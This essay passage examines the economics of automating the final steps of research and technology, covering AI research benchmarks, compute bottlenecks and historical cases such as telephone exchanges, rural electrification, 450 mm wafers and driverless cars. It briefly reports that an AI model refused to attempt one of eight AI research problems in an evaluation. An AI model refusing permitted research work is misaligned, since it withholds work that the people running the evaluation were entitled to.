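Research also consists of tasks, and some of them may stay expensive. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones (not the Jones of Jones and Tonetti) models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines, which include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. In the model, progress depends on the share of research tasks that machines can do, how well they do them, and how strongly the tasks complement each other.

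About two-thirds of research spending goes to salaries, and the rest goes to machines, buildings and materials. If everything in that third became infinitely productive while people kept their present tasks, research would progress only 2.25 times as fast for the same money. If AI could improve only half of the non-labour tasks, because the others need things like laboratory equipment, research would progress 1.44 times as fast.

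These results assume an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0.5. If machines also take over human research tasks, and people keep only a fraction ρ of the tasks they do today, infinitely productive machines multiply progress per dollar by

1/(⅔ρ)².

In the model, progress is proportional to the budget, so if research becomes nine times as productive, the same advance costs a ninth as much. The results therefore translate directly into reductions in the fixed costs of the earlier example, excluding testing and approval.

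| Human research tasks that machines take over | Progress per dollar | Cost of a $10m research project | Tasks worth automating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times | $4.4m | 0.2% |
| 25% | 4 times | $2.5m | 0.4% |
| 50% | 9 times | $1.1m | 0.9% |
| 90% | 225 times | $44,000 | 22.5% |
| 99% | 22,500 times | $444 | 100% |

Machines that can do half of researchers' work, however well, barely change which tasks are worth automating. Nearly all of the effect comes from automating the last part of research. The claim that cheap research will let people finish automating everything else therefore depends on fully automating research first.

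The last step in automating research, building an AI that can do all of a researcher's work, is more likely to be profitable than most last steps. Such an AI could help with thousands of different problems, so its developer would not depend on one small market. AI companies would also be their own first customers, because they would use it in their own research.

The table overstates the gains from AI because it assumes infinitely productive machines. Benjamin Jones calculates that to make research ten times as productive, machines would have to take over more than 60% of human research tasks and become 100 times better on average, or take over more than 80% and become ten times better. Taking over more tasks does little to lower costs if the machines are only just cheaper than the people they replace. Where discoveries get harder to make as a field advances, the long-run gain is smaller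 than the initial one.

The estimate of σ comes from his earlier work with a co-author on hundreds of scientific and technical fields, where the typical value was about 0.5. They studied different combinations of people, not the effect of improving machines. His more direct argument is that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. Like the falling share of income that goes to computers, this is weaker evidence about machines that could take over most of an economist's other tasks.

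The effect of AI will also differ by field. In pure mathematics or software design, nearly all of the work is thinking, so very capable AI could speed up progress enormously. In drug development or particle physics, much more of the work is running experiments. Last steps that need only better software should therefore become cheap well before those that need physical trials.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies a similar distinction to AI research. In its model, better technology lets AI do more research with the same amount of computing and also reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The model counts only the computing needed to run the AI researchers, so it leaves open whether a shortage of computing for their experiments could hold them back.

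### Can more thinking replace more experiments?

If researchers and computing are good substitutes, a large number of AI researchers could design their experiments so carefully that they would need few new computers. But if the two are complements, most of the new researchers would spend their time waiting for computers.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ from the past spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations from between 2014 and 2024. When computing becomes cheaper relative to wages, companies use more of it per employee, and σ measures how strongly they respond. If the relative price of computing halves and a company doubles its computing per employee, σ is 1. If the company quadruples it, σ is 2.

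The basic estimate of σ was 2.58, which would make researchers and computing strong substitutes. A second version assumed that researchers need to run experiments close in size to the latest models. Although computing had become much cheaper, the models had grown so much that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to a researcher's pay. The estimate under this assumption was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero extra researchers don't help without extra experiments.

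Whether better software alone could set off an explosion depends largely on which of the two versions is right. If σ is above 1, the feedback only has to outpace the rising difficulty of finding ideas. If σ is below 1, computing eventually limits the research effort, and an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find so quickly that even a fixed number of human researchers would produce one. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

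Neither estimate deserves much confidence. For lack of better data, both rely on the assumption that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training its models, a ratio taken from a single report about OpenAI in 2024. The second version needs data on how many large experiments each company could run, but this assumption fixes that number in advance. The basic estimate is also sensitive to the data used. It falls to 0.89 with a different measure of computing prices and to 1.49 (standard error 0.67) when the data start in 2020, and neither figure is clearly different from 1.

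Even if researchers and computing are complements, cheap AI researchers would reduce the cost of research. Suppose that each accounts for half the cost and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 0.5. By Benjamin Jones's reasoning, free researchers would make research four times as productive per dollar, so a $10m project would cost $2.5m, all of it for computing. Any further saving would have to come from cheaper computing or learning more from each experiment.

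### What AI researchers can do now

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how much AI models learn from each experiment. They devised eight AI research problems, on subjects such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model under test could only describe the experiments to run and interpret the results. A separate coding agent, the same one for every participant, wrote and ran the programs. This separated skill at choosing experiments from skill at programming.

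Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre processor. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and gave them the same coding agent and limits. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best human attempt became the standard.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it needed less than half the computing to reach the same result. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied between problems. The model refused to attempt one of the eight problems. The efficiency of the best models had been doubling every 14 months, but since December 2025 it has doubled about every three months.

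An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. If the cost of all research fell by the same factor of 32, the $10m project in the example would cost about $310,000, and developers would automate 3.2% of tasks instead of 0.1%. A second saving of that size would be much harder. At the study's price of $2.50 an hour, 40 hours on the processor costs $100, about 1% of the expert's bill but 35% of the AI's. Even if the AI itself were free, an attempt that used all 40 hours would still cost more than a third as much as it does now.

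Thinking may be able to replace some experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, think for longer between experiments, it became about 1.4 times as efficient for 53% more money, though the gain could be due to chance. They also asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments. The best models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the most accurate prediction possible, and if the trend continues, they will close 90% of it by October 2030. A researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to pay for the experiment. But all of these experiments were small enough to run on one processor, so they don't show whether AI research needs experiments close in size to the latest models.

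The three-month doubling time also describes only how quickly models reach results that an expert or another model has already reached. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared final scores, regardless of how much computing each attempt used, the models' scores relative to the experts' doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The slower trend may be the better guide to a last step that nobody has completed.

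None of the 540 AI solutions examined contained a new component. Most adjusted or combined published methods, and a few modified a published method. This is weak evidence that AI is less inventive than people, because the experts' solutions contained nothing new either. The problems may simply not have needed new inventions. Remaining tasks that can be solved with known methods could become cheap soon, but those that need a new idea might not.

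The problems also had quick and reliable scores, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, efficiency roughly halved for both models they tested, although four problems are too few to be sure of the effect.

The models also did not have to choose which problems to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer to testing this by asking models to judge pairs of AI safety research proposals. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and the estimated agreement among people was 77%. This weakness matters less for last stages than for science in general, because someone like a baker who wants a camera to check ingredients has already chosen the problem.

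Much of the work on leftover tasks would be engineering. In a test reported on 1 December, Opus 5.5 had up to 12 hours to improve each of 100 working scientific programs and beat the expert's solution on 86 (EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions on 86 of 100 Scientific Coding Tasks* (2026)).

### How close the feedback is to sustaining itself

AI that is better at research also brings self-sustaining acceleration closer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates how quickly research effort must grow for this acceleration to sustain itself as AI improves, measuring improvement with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rating of models' general ability. According to Jaffe and Sherburn's account of the result, each extra point on the index would have to add about 17% to research effort, but the speed-ups that AI companies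 had reported implied only about 9%.

That estimate leaves out improvement in choosing experiments. Judging by TasteVal, each extra point also lets AI researchers get about 16% more out of the same amount of computing for experiments. If this is included, progress sustains itself across most of the range of returns to better researchers that Cunningham and colleagues think plausible.

But the calculation assumes that AI directs every experiment and that no research money goes to people. If people still received a third of the money, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and it would not sustain itself at all if experiments took more than about 30% of spending. As in Benjamin Jones's model, the outcome depends on the last part of research that people still do.

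Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into the AI Futures Model, a forecast of AI progress, which moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They describe both exercises as naive extrapolations. Each assumes that a pattern measured on one processor holds for the much larger experiments that AI companies run.

### Laboratories and robots

All of these tests take place on computers. Automated physical experiments began earlier but have been much narrower. AI Engineer's *Autoresearch and automated experimentation* describes Adam, a "robot scientist" that in 2009 formed hypotheses about yeast, planned experiments, carried them out and interpreted the results. In Liverpool in 2020, a mobile robot moved between laboratory instruments to run chemistry experiments and used earlier observations to choose the next batch.

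Adam relied on much equipment that people had built for yeast research. An automated laboratory therefore has a fixed cost, and developers in a new field may have to pay it again. A developer of a robot electrician could not use Adam's laboratory and would need old buildings, or good imitations of them, and a safe way to find out what happens when the robot makes a mistake. If automation made the thinking cheaper, the developer would need fewer trials, but each one would still take time and materials.

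### Does each job need its own training?

Training a model for a particular job is another fixed cost. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who hosts a podcast about AI, notes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that a supply chain of companies now builds practice environments to teach AI models skills such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He thinks this spending is hard to reconcile with forecasts that AI will soon do all human work. He argues that if models will soon teach themselves on the job, as people do, there is little point in training them for each skill beforehand, and that if they won't, AGI is not close.

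A third possibility is that job-specific training remains necessary but becomes very cheap. Suppose training a model for an occupation costs $1m. That is $10 per worker in an occupation with 100,000 workers, but $50,000 per worker in a specialised job that only 20 people do, which may well be too much. If AI could build the practice environment and run the training for $10,000, the cost for the specialised job would fall to $500 per worker. AGI could then arrive without models that learn as people do, because automated research would make it affordable to train models even for specialised jobs.

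Automated research helps less with the unwritten knowledge that each firm has to gather for itself, such as which figures in its database are wrong. AI could do the technical part of the training cheaply, but the firm's own staff would have to supply the information and update it whenever something changed. A model that learned on the job would pick up this information as it worked.

Training a model for some jobs may also prepare it for others. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an Asterisk debate with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra asks how well training on easily collected data, such as games and simulations, carries over to messier tasks like booking flights. If it carries over well, the fixed cost of automating many of the remaining tasks would be close to zero.

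Cotra says there are no great tests of whether models learn general skills, because outsiders don't know what developers have trained them on. A model that does well at an unfamiliar-looking job may have learned a general skill, or it may have been trained on something very similar. Either could explain the broad improvement that Mertens and colleagues found across text-based tasks.

Patel doesn't expect a permanent halt. The essay's subtitle describes him as moderately pessimistic about the short term and explosively optimistic about the long term. If he is right about learning on the job, automation could look stuck for years and then finish quickly, because each unusual job would need its own investment until models can learn that way, and hardly any would afterwards.

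### Institutions as the slower constraint

Some of the last steps may stay slow however capable AI becomes. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they argue that the speed of that transformation will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. If a drug took four years to discover and eight to test, instant discovery would shorten the whole process only from twelve years to eight.

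Kapoor and colleagues think institutions can change. They want researchers to ask whether computer simulations could replace some drug testing and how regulators could work differently. They also criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Their position therefore implies a delay rather than a halt, with the length of the delay depending partly on reform.

Kapoor and colleagues are also less impressed than others by progress in automated research. Most tests of it use problems whose answers are easy to check, and they see a growing gap between AI's performance on these problems and on open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. TasteVal is open to the same criticism, since Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems that were easy to score.

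Patel gives a different explanation for slow adoption in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He argues that large companies have failed to transform their work with AI because the models lack basic abilities, such as learning continually, which makes it hard to get ordinary human-like work out of them. He denies that the cause is overly conservative managers. Companies hire people all the time without reorganising first, so they might adopt AI quickly once it could learn a job as a new employee does.

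This reply is convincing for much office work, where a manager can decide to try the technology and judge the results within weeks. It is weaker for clinical trials, because the law requires them and a more capable model can't speed up a side effect that takes five years to develop.

According to Kapoor and colleagues, many chief executives of AI companies expect superintelligence to remove such bottlenecks and compress a century of progress into a few years. For that to happen in medicine, AI would have to reduce the burden of testing as well as the cost of discovery, and it could do so without any change in the rules. Suppose one drug in ten passes its trials. If AI chose candidates so well that one in two passed, companies would need two sets of trials for each successful drug instead of ten. Each set would take as long as before, but testing would cost 80% less per successful drug.

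Regulators could also reduce the cost per task by approving a general system for many uses at once. If the $50,000 of testing and approval in the earlier example covered 100 similar tasks, it would add $500 to each. If research were also cheap enough, every task would be worth automating, and the 20% limit would disappear. Regulators could do this more easily for document sorting than for medical devices, which can harm patients differently with each new use.

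## Technologies that stopped short and technologies that were finished

Testing, approval and installation held technologies back long before anyone could hope to automate research, and the outcomes have varied widely. The American telephone company AT&T took nearly a century to automate its exchanges. Farms got electricity only after the government began lending money for power lines. The chip industry gave up on a larger silicon wafer. Driverless cars have lost some of their funders but carry passengers in several cities.

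### Ninety years to replace the telephone operator

In early telephone exchanges, operators connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch in 1889. AT&T, which provided most American telephone service, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. It converted its last manual exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island, in June 1978. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) used company archives, newspapers and census records to find out why the conversion took so long.

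AT&T tested automatic telephone switching equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor improved the service. The machines took about ten more years to match operators for speed and accuracy. In 1917 the company advised its regional subsidiaries to adopt them in large cities, where its engineers expected to need 70–80% fewer operators.

Replacing the switchboard also meant changing much of the business around it. Operators timed calls, wrote the tickets for billing and helped callers who didn't know a number. Dialling required new telephones, new directories, rewired exchanges and sometimes new buildings, and regulators had to approve any change in prices. In large cities, callers asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, and they couldn't dial the name until AT&T put letters next to the numbers on the dial.

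Feigenbaum and Gross built a model in which a firm gains from doing connected tasks the same way, either all by hand or all by machine. If a unit of service costs 70 cents when people do everything, then with plausible-looking values, mechanising only the switching raises the cost to 80 cents, because the machine doesn't fit the manual work around it. Mechanising everything cuts the cost to 30 cents, excluding equipment.

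AT&T had solved most of these problems by 1919, but it took another 59 years to convert the rest of its network. City size explains much of the order of conversion.

| Rank of city by population in 1910 | Share with at least some automatic switching by 1940 |
|---|---|
| 1–50 | 98% |
| 51–100 | 79% |
| 101–500 | 31% |
| Smaller cities in the sample | 7% |

Large cities gained most from automating telephone exchanges because operators' work grew faster than the number of subscribers. A network of n subscribers has n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, which is about half a million for 1,000 subscribers and over a billion for 45,000. If the cost of manual service rises in proportion to possible connections, as Feigenbaum and Gross assume, a town with a tenth as many subscribers saves only about a hundredth as much by automating.

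The assumption probably exaggerates the disadvantage of small towns. Feigenbaum and Gross note that some independent telephone companies bought Strowger's machines for small rural exchanges because these were hard to staff around the clock. A tiny exchange may need an operator all night to connect a few calls, so a machine could save more there than the number of connections suggests. The city data also end in 1940, when 60% of AT&T's service was on dial. It is reasonable to extend the explanation to the following 38 years, but the study doesn't test this directly.

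As AT&T grew, the scarcity of operators made automation more attractive. The company's need for operators grew faster than its number of subscribers, and one writer at the time warned that it would soon need most of the young women in American cities. But cities with tighter labour markets for young women didn't automate sooner, so the pressure seems to have come more from AT&T's own rising demand for operators than from a general shortage of workers.

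Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that AT&T was slow to automate because it was a regulated monopoly. Regulators limited the return it could earn on its capital, and buying equipment gave it grounds to ask for higher prices. Competition might have slowed automation by splitting each town's subscribers between several firms. Automation was no quicker in Britain and Australia, where the state ran the telephones. Both countries opened their first automatic exchange in 1912, but Britain did not close its last manual exchange until 1976, and Australia until 1991.

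People at the time expected mechanisation to finish sooner. In 1940 a congressional hearing was told that telephone service would be completely mechanised "in a few years". But even converted exchanges still needed operators, because callers wanted help with long-distance calls, emergencies and finding numbers. In towns and smaller cities, the number of operators fell by nearly half after dial service arrived.

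The economist Michael Webb compares AI with this case in 80,000 Hours' *Michael Webb on whether AI will soon cause job loss*. The comparison fits AI systems that engineers must adapt to each workplace much better than it fits chatbots, which even the smallest firm can use without buying equipment.

### Electricity for American farms

In the mid-1930s, about nine in ten American city homes had electricity, but only about one in ten farms did. The technology to connect the remaining farms already existed. But a mile of power line could serve dozens of homes in a city and perhaps three farms in the country, so private utilities either didn't build rural lines or asked farmers to pay for them.

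President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) in May 1935, and Congress made it permanent the following year. The agency lent money at low interest, mostly to cooperatives that farmers formed to build and run their own lines. The cooperatives used simpler, standardised designs with fewer poles, which cut the cost of a line from as much as $2,000 a mile to under $1,000.

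Cheaper construction and cheaper credit reinforced each other. Suppose a $2,000 line serves three farms, and its owner borrows at 8% and repays over 25 years. Each farm's share of the repayments is about $62 a year, not counting electricity. At 3% interest that share falls to $38, and if the line also costs only $1,000, it falls to $19. A farmer who would have refused service at $62 a year might well accept it at $19.

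About a third of farms had electricity by 1940, nearly four-fifths by 1950 and almost all by 1960. These figures don't show how much of the increase was due to the REA, because farm incomes also recovered after the Depression and private utilities extended some of their own lines, partly to keep the best customers from joining cooperatives.

Two studies compare counties that got power at different times. Carl Kitchens and Price Fishback, in *Flip the Switch* (2015), found that REA loans in the 1930s raised crop output and productivity and helped prevent a fall in land values, but had much smaller effects outside farming. Joshua Lewis and Edson Severnini (2020) found that rural counties with early access to the grid grew faster for decades afterwards. So the last farms were worth connecting, at least in many places, although the utilities couldn't have collected most of the benefit through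 electricity bills.

Neither study shows how long farms would have waited without the programme. The share of farms with electricity had been rising slowly before 1935, and line-building would probably have become cheaper anyway. Farmers also repaid nearly all the loans, which suggests that many lines could cover their costs at a low enough interest rate. The utilities' refusal therefore looks more like a long delay than a permanent halt, and public lending shortened the delay, perhaps by decades.

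### The wafer that nobody would pay for

Chipmakers print many chips at once on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. Larger wafers hold more chips, and over several decades the industry moved from wafers about an inch across to 300 mm. The next size was to be 450 mm, with 2.25 times the area. The largest chipmakers hoped to cut costs by 30% and wanted full-scale factories by 2018, according to Semiconductor Engineering.

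Other companies had to supply the machines that process the wafers, and every type of machine had to be ready before anyone could open a factory. Ellis (2010), an executive at SEMI, the equipment suppliers' trade association, accepted estimates that the suppliers would have to spend $25bn–$30bn on research. Together they could afford about $3.1bn of research in 2010, most of it already committed to other work. The new wafer would have taken roughly eight years of their entire research budget.

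The expected benefit was also in dispute. Processing the wafer accounts for only about 15% of the price of a microprocessor, so cutting that cost by 30% would make the microprocessor about 5% cheaper. SEMI estimated that larger wafers would save perhaps 8% overall.

The figure is low partly because some machines don't work faster on bigger wafers. A machine that scans the surface with a beam covers a fixed area each hour, so a larger wafer takes longer. The chipmakers' calculations assumed that all machines would turn out 2.31 times as many chips. Singer reported in *SEMI* that SEMI's members estimated only 1.24 times as many for beam machines.

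SEMI's members would have had to pay for the change, so they had a reason to emphasise its costs. Scotten Jones, whose company models the costs of chip factories, disputed Ellis's account in *Setting the record straight on 450mm vs. 300mm* (2010). McLellan (2022) reports in *Whatever Happened to 450mm Wafers?* that Jones's models showed a saving of 20–25%. Estimates of the gain therefore ranged from modest to substantial, and the project failed even though some well-informed people believed the higher figure.

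How the industry would divide the gains and the costs mattered more. Intel had paid for much of the move to 150 mm wafers and IBM for the move to 200 mm, but suppliers had borne most of the cost of 300 mm. *ISS 2007 REPORT* (LoPiccolo, 2007) quotes the analyst Dan Hutcheson, who thought the chipmakers had got "a huge deal". By his figures, suppliers' development costs doubled from $17 to $34 per square centimetre of capacity between the 200 mm and 300 mm generations, while chipmakers' factory costs fell from $12 to $9.

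Suppliers also lost sales when their machines became more productive. Before the move to 300 mm, they sold 800–1,200 steppers (the machines that print circuits on the wafer) a year. Afterwards they sold about 500 a year, Hutcheson told Singer. If a chipmaker needs half as many machines, its supplier has to double the price to earn the same revenue. Part of the saving chipmakers expected was therefore lost revenue for the suppliers they wanted to fund the research.

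Some money was available. Intel, TSMC, Samsung, IBM and GlobalFoundries formed a consortium in New York State to develop the machines, and suppliers were due to deliver more than 25 of them in 2013, according to the consortium's briefing, G450C (2013). Fudzilla's *ASML pulls plug on new generation of computer chips* reported that the consortium had committed about $825m over five years, more than half of it from suppliers, and that the state had promised another $200m. Even if both figures are right, together they come to about 4% of the $25bn estimate.

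### How the chipmakers backed out

Shang-Yi Chiang, then head of research at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, described his company's decision in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022). He thought the main purpose of larger wafers was for a big company "to squeeze a small guy out", since small firms could not afford the new factories or fill them. TSMC had benefited from this when its rivals were small, but by 2013 its main rivals were Intel and Samsung, which were both larger.

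Chiang gave TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, a rough calculation. TSMC had 6,000 research engineers and Intel perhaps 8,000. If each company needed 3,000 of them for the new, larger wafer, TSMC would have 3,000 left to work on better chips and Intel would have 5,000. TSMC's research staff for other work would fall from three-quarters the size of Intel's to three-fifths. TSMC could therefore lose by taking part, even if the larger wafer made every chip cheaper.

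Chang agreed after at least ten internal meetings. In July 2013, at a private meeting in San Francisco, Intel's manufacturing chief asked the others to share the cost. Samsung's representatives said nothing, and Chiang announced that TSMC's priority was advanced technology. By Chiang's account, this ended the project almost immediately.

The 450 mm effort probably ended more slowly than Chiang remembers. In May 2014 Intel still said that 450 mm was part of its plans for later in the decade, but that it couldn't proceed alone. McLellan quotes Scotten Jones as saying that Intel withdrew its staff that year because its existing factories had too little work and it had an unused factory building. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced printing machines, paused its own 450 mm work until customers wanted it, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *WWK*. The consortium closed at the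 end of 2016 without starting a second phase (McGrath 2017, *No Sign of 450mm on the Horizon*).

These accounts agree that no company would bear the cost alone, but they differ on which withdrawal was decisive. SemiWiki treats Chiang's version as only one interpretation.

Chips kept improving without the larger wafer. Shrinking everything on a chip by a third in each direction fits 2.25 times as many chips on the same wafer, which matches the increase in area that 450 mm offered. Making smaller features costs more per wafer, but it also makes chips faster and more efficient, which a larger wafer doesn't. ASML spent 20 years developing machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light, and these entered large-scale production in 2019 (ASML's *A 20-year dream becomes reality*). McLellan writes that when the project ran into financial trouble, the chipmakers that most needed it bought large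 stakes in ASML. The industry was able to pay for an expensive last step when its largest customers wanted it enough.

In 2022 McLellan knew of no remaining research on machines for 450 mm wafers. Chipmakers are still making long-term plans around the older 300 mm size. In July 2026, as supplies of 300 mm wafers tightened, the memory-chip maker Micron announced a ten-year supply agreement with the wafer maker GlobalWafers, along with $500m in support (Chen (2026), in *Micron's 10-year deal with GlobalWafers signals tighter 12-inch supply*). Hutcheson predicted in 2014 that 450 mm factories would begin production between 2020 and 2025. That period has passed, and the move to 450 mm is the clearest halt among the cases here, though the halt has lasted only about ten years.

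### Driverless cars: the same problem, different funders

Ford and Volkswagen invested billions of dollars in Argo AI, a company developing driverless cars, and closed it in October 2022. Ford wrote off $2.7bn. Ford said that driverless cars were still a long way from being profitable on a large scale, and that it might not need to develop the technology itself. It shifted its work to systems that help a human driver.

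General Motors made a similar choice two years later. It had spent more than $10bn on its subsidiary Cruise, whose driverless taxis were already carrying passengers by October 2023. That month, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a Cruise car then dragged her along the street. California suspended Cruise's permits, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxis, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. It moved the technical work to Super Cruise, which steers the car while the driver watches the road.

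Both companies could sell a partial version in cars they already made, so under the rule for continuing research, only what full automation would add counted. But Google, which started its project in 2009, made no cars. When it let employees try a system that needed a supervising driver, they stopped paying attention to the road, and Google decided that only a driverless car was worth building. The project later became Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent, Alphabet, whose advertising income could cover years of losses.

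This fits the economic argument that a newcomer may finish what an incumbent won't, but other factors could also explain the outcome. Cruise lost the trust of regulators, and Waymo may simply have had better technology. Ford's comment that it needn't develop the technology itself suggests that a carmaker may also stop because it can wait for someone else to pay for the research and then buy the result.

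By 18 November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune. The company found that, in over 270 million driverless miles up to June, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo carried out the analysis itself, but the difference is large enough that moderate errors in the comparison wouldn't reverse it.

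A driverless car can have a good average record and still mishandle rare situations. On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several of them entered a stretch closed for construction. One tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, but it stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

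The rising cost of accuracy therefore still matters to Waymo, even though its cars already have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But Waymo can leave out freeways and still run its city service, so it can earn revenue while it works on the remaining problems. We can't tell from its ride numbers whether that service is profitable, or whether the company will ever want to serve small towns, where cars would spend more time waiting for passengers.

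### What separated halt, delay and completion

| Technology | What was missing | Who stood to gain | Who paid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic telephone exchanges | Conversion of small exchanges | AT&T and its customers | AT&T | Finished in 1978 |
| Farm electricity | Power lines | Farmers | Cooperatives with public loans, and utilities | Nearly complete by 1960 |
| 450 mm wafers | A full set of new machines | Mainly the largest chipmakers | Suppliers and chipmakers, briefly | Halted by the end of 2016 |
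| Driverless cars | Reliability in rare situations and service in more places | Passengers and operators | Alphabet and other investors; Ford, Volkswagen and General Motors stopped | In use in some cities, unfinished |

Public money helped farms a great deal, where the technology existed and the government mainly had to lend enough for poles and wire. It did much less elsewhere. State ownership didn't speed up telephone automation in Britain or Australia, and New York's $200m was tiny compared with the cost of a new generation of machines. Public funding helps when it closes the gap between cost and reward, but a government that runs a service may have no more reason than a company to close that gap for a village exchange.

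A patient funder clearly helped Waymo, although calling Alphabet patient involves some hindsight. If it had closed Waymo in 2024, the same spending would look like stubbornness. AT&T was patient too, but its steady income didn't make it convert Catalina's telephone exchange any sooner.

Falling costs explain more of the telephone case. Switches improved and towns grew, so each year more exchanges became worth converting. AT&T could also convert them one at a time, and its own subsidiary made the equipment, so the company that paid for a better switch received the savings. The 450 mm wafer had none of these advantages. Development costs had risen with each new wafer size, the whole industry had to change over at the same time, and most of the savings would have gone to the suppliers' customers.

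This difference seems to matter more than the total cost. The chip industry could pay for extreme ultraviolet light, and AT&T spent decades rebuilding its network. A last step is easier to finish if it can be divided into parts that each earn a return, or if whoever pays for it also gets most of the benefit. Automating many unrelated tasks resembles the telephone case in that it can be done in parts. It resembles the wafer case when several companies have to change their systems together before any of them gains.

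Good substitutes also made stopping easier. Chipmakers could put more circuits on a 300 mm wafer, carmakers could sell driver assistance, and small towns could keep their operators. Farmers had poorer substitutes, such as kerosene lamps and their own small generators, so they had more reason to demand government help. This roughly matches *Data-Driven Automation*, where automation halts only if substitutes are good, so the halt does little harm.

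### The failures that history leaves out

Four cases can show how a technology gets finished or abandoned, but not how often each happens. People use finished technologies and historians write about them, while many abandoned ones leave little trace. Suppose 100 technologies reach their last stages, and companies finish 60 and abandon 40. If histories record 90% of the finished ones and 10% of the abandoned ones, a reader will find 54 finished and 4 abandoned, and conclude that 93% were finished when the true figure is 60%.

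We know about the 450 mm wafer because some of the world's largest companies announced it. Even so, Chiang described the San Francisco meeting only at the end of a three-hour interview, when the interviewer asked whether they had missed anything. According to the argument, companies will abandon small, unprofitable last steps, which are also the steps least likely to leave a record.

The bias can also run the other way, because a search for technologies that stalled when the last steps didn't pay will overlook the many that companies finished without difficulty. To estimate how often technologies stall, researchers would have to list projects while they were still unfinished and follow all of them.

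The end date of such a count would matter as well. Feigenbaum and Gross could identify an automatic exchange in only 332 of their 2,992 cities by 1940, or about 11%, though those cities were so large that about half the American population already lived in a place with some automatic switching. Automation was still spreading, but a researcher that year might have concluded that it had stopped at the big cities. Farm electrification would have looked stalled in 1934 too. The same caution applies to the 450 mm wafer, which could return if chipmakers run out of ways to shrink their circuits.

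None of these companies had machines that could do the remaining research. How much such machines would have helped depends on what was missing. Farms needed poles and wire, and small telephone exchanges needed equipment that AT&T had already designed, so cheaper research would have helped only by producing cheaper designs. For driverless cars, much of the remaining work is software and testing, and AI that could find and fix rare failures might save years of spending. Cheaper research would also have helped the wafer, since most of the suppliers' $25bn bill was for research and development. But if AI had done that work for a tenth of the price, the suppliers would still have had to spend $2.5bn on machines that their customers would buy in smaller numbers.
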